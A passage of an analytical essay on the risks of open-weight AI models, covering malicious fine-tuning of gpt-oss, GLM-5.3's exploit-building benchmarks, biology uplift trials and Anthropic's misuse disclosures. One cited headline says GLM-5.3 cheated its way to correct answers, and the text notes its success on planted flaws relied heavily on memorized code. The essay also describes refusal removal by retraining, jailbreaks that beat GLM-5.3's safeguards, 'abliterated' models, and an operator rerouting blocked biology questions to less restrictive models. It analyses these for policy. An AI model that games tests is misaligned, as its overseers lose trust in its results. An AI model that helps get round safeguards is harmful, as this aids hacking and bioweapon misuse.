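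Both sides also have money at stake. More use of open models means more chip sales for Nvidia, as Shepard (2026) notes. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) adds that Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, welcomes the pressure on prices. Forlini also writes that OpenAI may not want the government deciding which models companies can offer. Hugging Face, another signatory, runs the main platform for sharing open models.

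Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its models were the ones that refused to help. Amodei denied wanting to shield that business, according to Axios, and his opposition to a ban supports his denial, since a ban would have removed cheap competitors from the American market. But he also called for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Both measures would slow his Chinese rivals, whether or not they improve security.

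The same interests affect the evidence. Scale AI, whose researchers carried out the refusal study, signed the letter, and so did CrowdStrike, the source of much of what is known about the ARTEX attacks. CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek was Vapor Panda's main model is a little more credible because it is awkward for a cause the company had publicly supported.

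## gpt-oss and GLM-5.3: what tests can show before any harm

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. Most such tests harm no one, and a developer can have the results before anyone else has a copy of the model.

The developers of two open-weight models had such results before release, and only one set was reassuring. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, had limited success, and released the model. A year later Z.AI found that GLM-5.3 was getting better at hacking faster than the company had expected. It delayed releasing the weights for about two weeks.

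### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open-weight model by counting how often it refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are of little use in judging a model that other people can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker by retraining gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing who could not have built such a model from scratch.

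The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text.

They judged the results against a level OpenAI calls High. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already placed o3, one of its closed models, below High in both domains, so a retrained gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 should also be below High.

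In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests and found it about level with o3, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with web access. In hacking, the extra training raised the model's score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, leaving it below o3's. Neither model completed an attack on any of five simulated company networks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker can make that many attempts on a program on their own computer, but would probably be noticed doing it on somebody else's live system.

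The other comparison was with open-weight models already available for download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one of these existing models scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology but would not advance it substantially. Their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

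### What the conclusion depends on

For the biology tests, the researchers compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse, to represent an attacker who gets around every safeguard. Customers of the real o3 service faced refusals and could lose their accounts, so gpt-oss may have added more to what an attacker could actually get than the scores suggest. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that gpt-oss was below High than that it added little to closed services.

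The comparison with open models errs in the opposite direction. The researchers retrained gpt-oss but not its rivals, as they acknowledge, so they underestimated what an attacker could already have made from DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2. This makes their conclusion safer, but one of the four test results does not fit it. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss clearly beat every open rival, even before the retraining. Scientists wrote that test's questions about procedures they had used in the laboratory and that nobody could look up online. It is arguably the closest of the four tests to the practical problems that stop a novice, so its result deserves more weight than any of the other three.

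The conclusion also depends on no attacker being able to get much more out of the model than OpenAI did. OpenAI's researchers note that their training sets were small and their tools basic. Many of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow programs or giving up too early, and a better agent framework might correct some of these without changing the weights. The researchers expected further training to add little because gpt-oss had already received so much.

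GLM-5.3 is a reason to be careful with that expectation. Z.AI made it by training GLM-5.2 further, without replacing the base model. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model's score on one hacking test rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Z.AI may well have spent far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker, and GLM-5.2 may have had more room to improve. Even so, the finding that further training adds little was about one model in 2025, and other developers can't assume it applies to theirs.

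The study also found little benefit from OpenAI's filtering of biological material. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. This is compatible with the British finding that filtering is so effective, because the British researchers removed dangerous material altogether, while halving a dataset may leave enough for the model to learn from.

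### How quickly the baselines moved

When gpt-oss appeared, the closed baseline, o3, no longer represented the best that closed models could do in biology. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, while o3 was below that threshold.

o3 was still among OpenAI's best models at hacking, and it was well below High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex later became the first model OpenAI treated as High in that area. Open models were also catching up. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 6 to 10 months behind the frontier for most of 2025, and Semafor reported that the gap then narrowed to 4 to 7 months.

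These changes don't undermine the study's findings about gpt-oss. If anything, the model adds less risk now than it did in 2025, because an attacker can download something better. But the study is no longer a good precedent for new releases, because a model that only matches the best open ones is now far more capable than it would have been in 2025. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of open releases could reach High without any single large step.

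### Fifty exploits in 410 runs

An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner never allowed, such as reading private files. Building one is usually harder than finding the flaw, because the attacker often has to combine several small footholds. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model it announced in April 2026, to combine footholds in this way. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

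On September 29, Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the Chinese model can also build complete exploits on its own. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* give the counts. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describe separate tests by the security company Irregular. My Big Plunge reported Z.AI's figures.

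| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for Chrome's V8 engine | Anthropic | 50 of 410 runs (12%) | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
| Binary Exploitation: taking full control of a program | Anthropic | 4 of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks in several stages on simulated networks | Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test |
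| ExploitBench: average score with partial credit | Z.AI | 54.4% | GLM-5.2: 24.4% |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed within a six-hour budget | Z.AI | 130 | GLM-5.2: 39 |

The 12% and 54.4% figures come from the same benchmark and don't conflict, because Z.AI gave credit for each step towards an exploit, while Anthropic counted only completed exploits.

The difference between 50 and 56 successes is too small to show that either model is better. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so the 410 runs were presumably ten attempts at each, and a handful of easy tasks may account for many of the successes. In the second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at four tasks and GLM-5.2 at none. That comparison alone would be weak evidence, because if the two models were equally good and had four successes between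 them, all four would go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time. But three other models also scored zero, which makes luck an unlikely explanation.

Memorization is a more serious problem. In another of Irregular's tests, models had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change without understanding why it is dangerous. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. Memorization is less likely to explain GLM-5.3's results when Anthropic's researchers used it to search for unknown flaws. In one session, it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read any file on a visitor's computer. Skilled people guided that search, so the result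 does not show that a novice could do the same.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, had published its own assessment on September 17. According to Fasano and colleagues and The Straits Times, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. That is roughly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3.

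### Which comparison matters to an attacker

Mythos Preview, the comparison that made headlines, is a poor baseline for marginal risk because criminals could not get it. They could get GLM-5.2, which completed none of the 100 tasks in Anthropic's second test. Against that baseline, the probability of necessity for GLM-5.3's four successes is close to 100%. Kimi K3, whose weights came out about a month before GLM-5.3's, would have been a fairer open baseline. It also scored zero on that test, although *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a score of 32% on ExploitBench.

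Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed models that anyone could pay for, both did better than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in Z.AI's own tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Whether an attacker could have used them instead depends on their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. People who download a model's weights can also remove any safeguards it was released with, as CAISI had already pointed out about open-weight models in general.

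Tom's Hardware argues that cost may be the biggest obstacle to misuse. It estimates that producing 100 million tokens with the full model on a rented server would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. This assumes the server handles one request at a time, but such servers normally handle many at once, so the real cost per token should be much lower. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention, for $20.40. That was the price on Z.AI's paid service, where the company could in principle see the work and stop it. As with DeepSeek, a low price on the developer's service is not an effect of open weights.

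### Who wanted GLM-5.3 to look dangerous?

Anthropic competes with Z.AI for customers, and many of Anthropic's customers have been moving to cheaper open models. Tom's Hardware mentions this, along with Anthropic's plans to go public, and speculates that closed developers are turning against open weights for commercial reasons. Readers should be most careful with the parts of the report that nobody else can easily check, such as the finding that Claude's safeguards held.

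The claim about ability needs less caution because Z.AI, the model's developer, made it first. Z.AI had every reason to advertise a model that was good at security work, and its published scores are at least as striking as Anthropic's. CAISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions. The findings on refusals are less consistent. Tom's Hardware says the unaltered model refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models do, but the model refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, so refusal rates evidently depend a lot on how testers ask.

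### Two weeks' warning

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on its own service on August 14 and promised to release the weights after about two more weeks of safety testing. In the meantime, selected security partners had early access. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons.

The company also warned the people whose software was at risk. Working with Chinese security teams, it had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects and rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity. By the launch it had made 53 public and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. Warning projects before releasing the weights is the right order, but two weeks is very little time. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and users have to install a fix after somebody writes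 it. A large share of the other 2,383 flaws probably remained unfixed when the weights came out, and anyone with a copy could start looking for them. Defenders with Mythos Preview had a head start of about four months, which must have helped, though nobody has published how many of the company's flaws they had also found.

The systems that Z.AI added to screen requests and monitor the model's work run on its own service, so they do not cover copies of the model run elsewhere. Of the protections it announced, only the training to refuse malicious tasks was released with the weights.

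*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that the episode lent credibility to both sides of the open-weights debate. Supporters could point to a developer that tested its model, disclosed its findings and waited before release, while critics, including OpenAI president Greg Brockman, could point to the model it then released.

### Harm since the release

The closest link so far between GLM-5.3 and a real harm is the South Korean bank thefts, in which the attacker ran the model through Claude Code. The attacker also used ARTEX and Grok 4.6, and the case doesn't show that the thefts depended on GLM-5.3. Because private copies are so hard to trace, three months without a clearer case would be weak evidence of how often people misuse the model.

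The FBI found that the ARTEX attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, although the weights of GLM-5.3 had been available for weeks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed none of the tasks in Anthropic's Binary Exploitation test. The attackers seem to have cared more about price and weak refusals than about skill at building exploits, which they hardly needed against old keys and weak passwords. Ranking open models by exploit tests would therefore have misidentified the most dangerous one that autumn.

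### Should ability count before there is a victim?

A sound test can count against the marginal-risk claim before anyone is harmed, because that claim is about risk. The claim that open weights will never cause serious harm is about events, so a test can't refute it.

Developers already take precautions based on a model's abilities alone. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and Z.AI delayed releasing its weights, because of what the models did in tests. OpenAI applied extra safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High capability level. The case for such caution is stronger with open weights, because the developer of a closed model can still tighten access after the first victim if it was too optimistic. Where private use leaves no trace, a policy of waiting for proven harm may also miss harm that has already happened.

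Closed models can also give early warning of dangerous abilities in open models. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, suggested watching closed models as "leading indicators", because open models are likely to show similar abilities within months or years. Mythos Preview was one such indicator, and a government that took it seriously in April had about four months to help hospitals and utilities repair their systems before GLM-5.3 appeared. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thought the danger had arrived even earlier, because a private assistant without guardrails that can help with every stage of a break-in is more useful to attackers than a brilliant exploit-builder.

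However, a benchmark bears mainly on the chance of success, which is only one of the four quantities that Murray and colleagues multiply to estimate damage. Even there it can mislead. The Decoder points out that the British institute's tests had no defenders fighting back. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant says that most of the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks are not very good, and that attackers' skill lags behind their ambition. The consultant was speaking in June, before the ARTEX campaigns, but the cryptocurrency thief who ended up with nothing fits that description.

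Test scores are also hard to interpret because attacking and defending software take largely the same abilities. The 2,436 software flaws Z.AI reports are evidence of danger if criminals find them first and of benefit if the projects repair them, but the test score is the same either way. Blocking every model with a high score would block most good programming models, including the ones defenders want.

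Tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. Wallace and colleagues say that poor performance on their simulated networks is a strong sign that a model lacks key skills, but that good performance does not guarantee it has reached High. So in August 2025 OpenAI had fairly good evidence that gpt-oss would not run a cyberattack by itself. The evidence that GLM-5.3 will increase the number of successful attacks is weaker, although the tests themselves are more impressive. It is still enough to justify a delay and a warning, because a delay does little harm if the fear proves unfounded. Withholding such a model permanently would also give up its defensive uses, and justifying that would require some estimate of what attackers would do with it.

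All of this depends on someone running the right tests, and for most open-weight models nobody does. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that developers still use evaluation methods designed for closed models, which miss the risks particular to open weights. They proposed four criteria for better evaluation and checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. The other 36 aren't necessarily dangerous, and many were probably too weak for the missing tests to matter. But their developers could not cite a thorough test as evidence of safety, and if one of those models were later used in an attack, investigators would have no good record of what it could do when it was released.

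## Biological weapons: trials in place of a traced attack

No public investigation has traced a biological attack to an AI model, open-weight or closed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in early 2026 that no AI-enabled attack had yet happened, and no report since then has identified one. Cases of hacking and abuse imagery have victims, seized laptops and attackers' transcripts to examine, but there is no such evidence for biological attacks.

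Biological weapons are still the domain that people most often say could settle the argument over open weights. An engineered virus could spread around the world while vaccines were still in development, and if an open-weight model had helped make it, the developer could not withdraw the weights. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that an epidemic caused by a lone attacker's virus might kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. A loss of that size could outweigh all the benefits of open release, which no data theft is likely to do. The estimate is a judgement based on related cases and expert opinion, because nobody has carried out such an attack.

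Without attacks to study, researchers run trials instead. Volunteers try part of the work of making a biological weapon, using harmless materials or only a computer, and researchers compare those who have an AI model with those who don't.

### The missing control group

The first studies made no such comparison. In 2023, students without scientific training at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology questioned chatbots for an hour and got a list of dangerous viruses and some general advice. Later that year, Gopal and colleagues ran a hackathon in which participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of the open-weight model Llama 2, Meta's original and one that the researchers had fine-tuned to stop refusing. The original usually refused. According to the researchers, the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information about obtaining a pandemic virus.

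Critics objected that neither exercise had a control group with only internet access. Much of the information came from published papers, so a volunteer with a search engine might have found it too. The hackathon was good evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals, but it did not show whether the model gave anyone information they could not have looked up.

In January 2024, RAND published an exercise that compared planning a biological attack with and without a chatbot. Twelve teams of three spent up to seven weeks planning an attack on paper. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two chatbots. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. With so few teams, only a very large effect could have been statistically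 significant. The chatbots also refused some requests, which an altered open-weight model would not have done.

OpenAI ran a larger trial at about the same time, involving 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and chance could explain both differences.

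These trials measured plans and answers, and by 2025 AI models had become very good at both. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. It was unknown whether a novice could use such a model to do the physical work.

### A randomised trial in a working laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisation recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician from outside the team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had at most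 ten participants or were short.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Before the random assignment, staff trained everyone in laboratory safety and, for four hours, in using AI models. Staff set goals but did not teach laboratory techniques or give instructions. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

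The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That is not strong evidence that the models were useless, because so few people finished in either group. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

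Other results suggest a small benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a larger share of people reach the step for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

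A study of computer-based work in the same month found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a 13-hour limit. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The sample was small, though, and only ten people did most of the written tests.

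The novices may have made the models perform worse. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with AI scored 28% on one virology test and leading experts scored 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own.

### How many successes depended on the models

The formula for the probability of necessity turns each ratio into the share of successes that would not have happened without AI. A ratio below 1 gives a negative number, which the table shows as zero.

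| Result | Success rate with AI divided by rate without (95% interval) | Share of successes that depended on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0% (0 to 62%) |
| A typical laboratory task, all tasks pooled (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 30% (0 to 62%) |
| Correct answers to computer-based problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 76% (62 to 85%) |

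The pooled laboratory result is below the doubling that American courts look for, but its interval includes both a doubling and no effect. The computer-based result is well above a doubling, if "4.16 times as accurate" means a ratio of success rates. But success there meant giving correct answers, which falls far short of producing a working virus.

The formula also assumes that the model never spoils an attempt, but in the laboratory it did. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The true shares may therefore be higher. For the cell-growing task, Tian and Pearl's limits put the share between 20% and 65%, before any allowance for chance. A larger trial would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but it would not settle where in this range the share lies, because nobody can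 observe the same person attempting the task both with and without AI.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a study by researchers from RAND and SecureBio, helps show how much damage the wrong answers did. The researchers re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, including those for a task that began with a planning step done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far as having planned correctly. The notebooks showed that by their last attempt, 31 of the 60 were following a plan that could not have worked.

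Twelve people went on to succeed, which is 21% of the 56 who were counted as having planned correctly but 41% of the 29 who actually had. Poor manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, and bad advice was a larger one. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

A repeat of the trial would probably find a bigger benefit today. The size of the increase is hard to estimate from the transcripts, because the 29 people who planned correctly may also have been more careful workers, and the others might have failed in the lab even with good advice.

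### From a harmless task to an attack

The work was easier in the trial than it would be in a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and the participants did not have to avoid the police. Active Site also divided the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a whole project.

Other features of the trial made the work harder for participants than it would be for a real attacker. A determined attacker could work more than four hours a day, continue beyond eight weeks, study at home and ask others for help. The attacker would also have more reason to learn to use the models well, whereas 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a first-hand account of the trial, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate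 the real effect.

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much AI help in the laboratory would raise the risk of an attack. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold benefit. By the formula, AI would then account for 80% of the laboratory successes but only half of the outbreaks. The forecasters evidently think that laboratory skill is one of several barriers, and that the others would mostly remain.

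Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that even that barrier is weaker than it looks, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task the organisers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But fewer than 7% of that group completed all three core tasks in the eight weeks.

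Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* recommends that researchers describe the assumed attacker before they run a test, including skill, prior knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Active Site tested people with hardly any knowledge, no colleagues, an excellent laboratory and two months. Few real attackers would fit that description. A trained biologist who wanted to cause harm would have less to learn but could get much further with good advice, and in OpenAI's 2024 trial the biologists seemed to gain more than the students. GovAI wants researchers to start pilot studies of experts now, because trials of experts will be harder to design.

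Active Site's trial compared closed models with the internet, which is its most important limit for a decision about open release. The developers had also switched off the filters that normally screen biology questions. The trial therefore estimates what AI adds, but measuring directly what open weights add would require a third group using an open-weight model. The closed models would also need their usual safeguards.

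Those safeguards may not have been much of an obstacle in 2025. Almost 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models. The participants were answering test questions, though, and a person with openly violent plans might have been refused more often. If the information was that easily available from closed services, an open-weight model of equal ability added little to what people could already get.

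Closed developers have since become much stricter. Anthropic now blocks a wide range of biology questions on its newest models. This raises the marginal risk of an equally capable open-weight model, just as the limits on Grok raised the marginal risk of open-weight image models.

### What Anthropic found in its records

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), this was, to its knowledge, the first time a private company had published such evidence about its own platform. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

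The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days and rerouted biology questions to other companies' models, which were less likely to refuse.

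In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to two of the weakest, which Anthropic judged had given mainly clerical help. Users in the other three cases met little resistance. In one, a reseller's customer used the much more capable Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis, in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons.

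None of these cases is a verified harm, and all of the research had possible medical uses. The New York Times' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), goes further than the disclosure, since Anthropic blocked only part of the work and did not say that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for approved users, which only a closed developer can run.

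If the scientists had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no filter would have flagged the grant application, and Anthropic's investigators would have had no accounts to connect. The company also searched 30 days of activity by institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody could run that search across private copies of a model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes the same point about the disclosure and reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for a model whose refusals someone has removed.

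Even without the logs, however, the research would have been partly visible. Grant applications go to funding bodies, scientists publish results, and intelligence agencies watch military institutes. The logs added early and unusually detailed knowledge of the plans.

Even with closed access, Anthropic could not always see how its models were used. The platform in the first case used a service that keeps no record of customers' requests, and the reseller in the third mixed the messages of more than a dozen customers. Once the first platform began sending questions to other models, Anthropic could see the code that redirected them, because Claude had written much of it, but not the other models' answers. Anthropic does not say whether any of those models had open weights.

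Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times that researchers in Russia, China and North Korea should be denied "these extraordinarily capable models". Anthropic can try to deny them Claude, but this will achieve much less if they can use an open-weight model of similar ability instead. Anyone who accepts Weber's argument therefore has a reason to object to releasing such a model openly. The disclosure does not establish that such a model exists.

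### The anthrax letters

Even if an attack happened, proving that a model had contributed could take years. The best guide is the last deadly biological attack in the United States, which happened before modern chatbots existed.

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. For years the FBI focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". Hatfill was innocent, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million. By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, who researched anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory. Ivins killed himself that July, before prosecutors filed charges, so no court tested the evidence against him.

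The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years after the first letters, naming Ivins as the sole culprit. A year later, a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax had come from. A developer that released an open-weight model every six months would have released 16 between the first letters and the closing of the case.

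This was a fairly favourable case for investigators, because the letters made it obvious that a crime had taken place and few laboratories had worked with the material. An attack with a contagious virus might be mistaken for a natural outbreak for weeks or permanently, which is one reason Anthropic gives for its concern about the mosquito-borne virus.

All that work went into finding out who had done it. To count the attack against an open-weight model, investigators would then have to find the attacker's computer, recover the prompts and judge whether the model's advice had made a difference. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the last step would have been the hardest, because he had worked with anthrax for decades. He might well have asked a chatbot questions, but he would hardly have needed the answers. The same conversation on the laptop of someone with no training would be far stronger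 evidence against the model.

### Waiting for a victim

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter want protections tied to "demonstrated harms". In biology there is a respectable argument for that position, because fears about AI and biological weapons have repeatedly gone beyond the evidence. If a government had banned open weights because of the 2023 hackathon, it would have relied on a study without a control group. Before Active Site's results came out, biology experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did. Restrictions would also do harm from the first day, partly through lost medical research.

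The argument against waiting starts from how rare such attacks are. Righetti imagines a future AI system that lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. Without new defences, he estimates, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower figures, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

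If the higher rate of 1.0% is correct, the chance of ten years without an attack would be about 90%, compared with 98.5% at the lower rate. Ten years without an attack would therefore favour the lower rate by only 1.09 to 1, which is little reason for reassurance. Over the same period, the additional expected deaths would reach 120,000. Waiting for a verified harm in these conditions means accepting most of the risk while learning almost nothing about which rate is correct.

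These numbers are uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher rate runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and no model has yet reached the level of ability he describes. But the argument doesn't depend on precise figures, because it applies to any harm that is rare enough to go a decade without occurring and large enough to matter when it does.

A decision to withhold a model can rest on evidence without waiting for a victim, because a controlled trial can produce results in months without hurting anyone. It was fair to demand a control group after the 2023 studies, and researchers then supplied one. The trial results available by early 2026 made a weak case for withholding language models of mid-2025 ability on biological grounds. Those results are much less informative about the models of late 2026.

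The main difficulty is that trial results arrive late. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced the models it tested. GovAI suggests running such a trial every six months, and says that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. A closed developer can still turn on those safeguards if a bad result comes late, but an open developer needs the result before release. OpenAI released gpt-oss while Active Site's participants were still at work. After hostile retraining, gpt-oss roughly matched o3, one of the models in the trial, on written biology tests. If the trial had then found a fivefold benefit, OpenAI could have added restrictions to o3 but not to the copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

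A reassuring trial would not prove a model safe either. The computer scientist David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", according to the threat actor taxonomy. In the same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Given that much doubt about the most capable models in biology, it seems reasonable to expect more evidence of safety from developers who release open weights, because they cannot correct a mistake after release.

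### Filtered models and biological design tools

Even a clear biological harm would count against some open-weight models much more than others, partly because developers can choose what a model learns.

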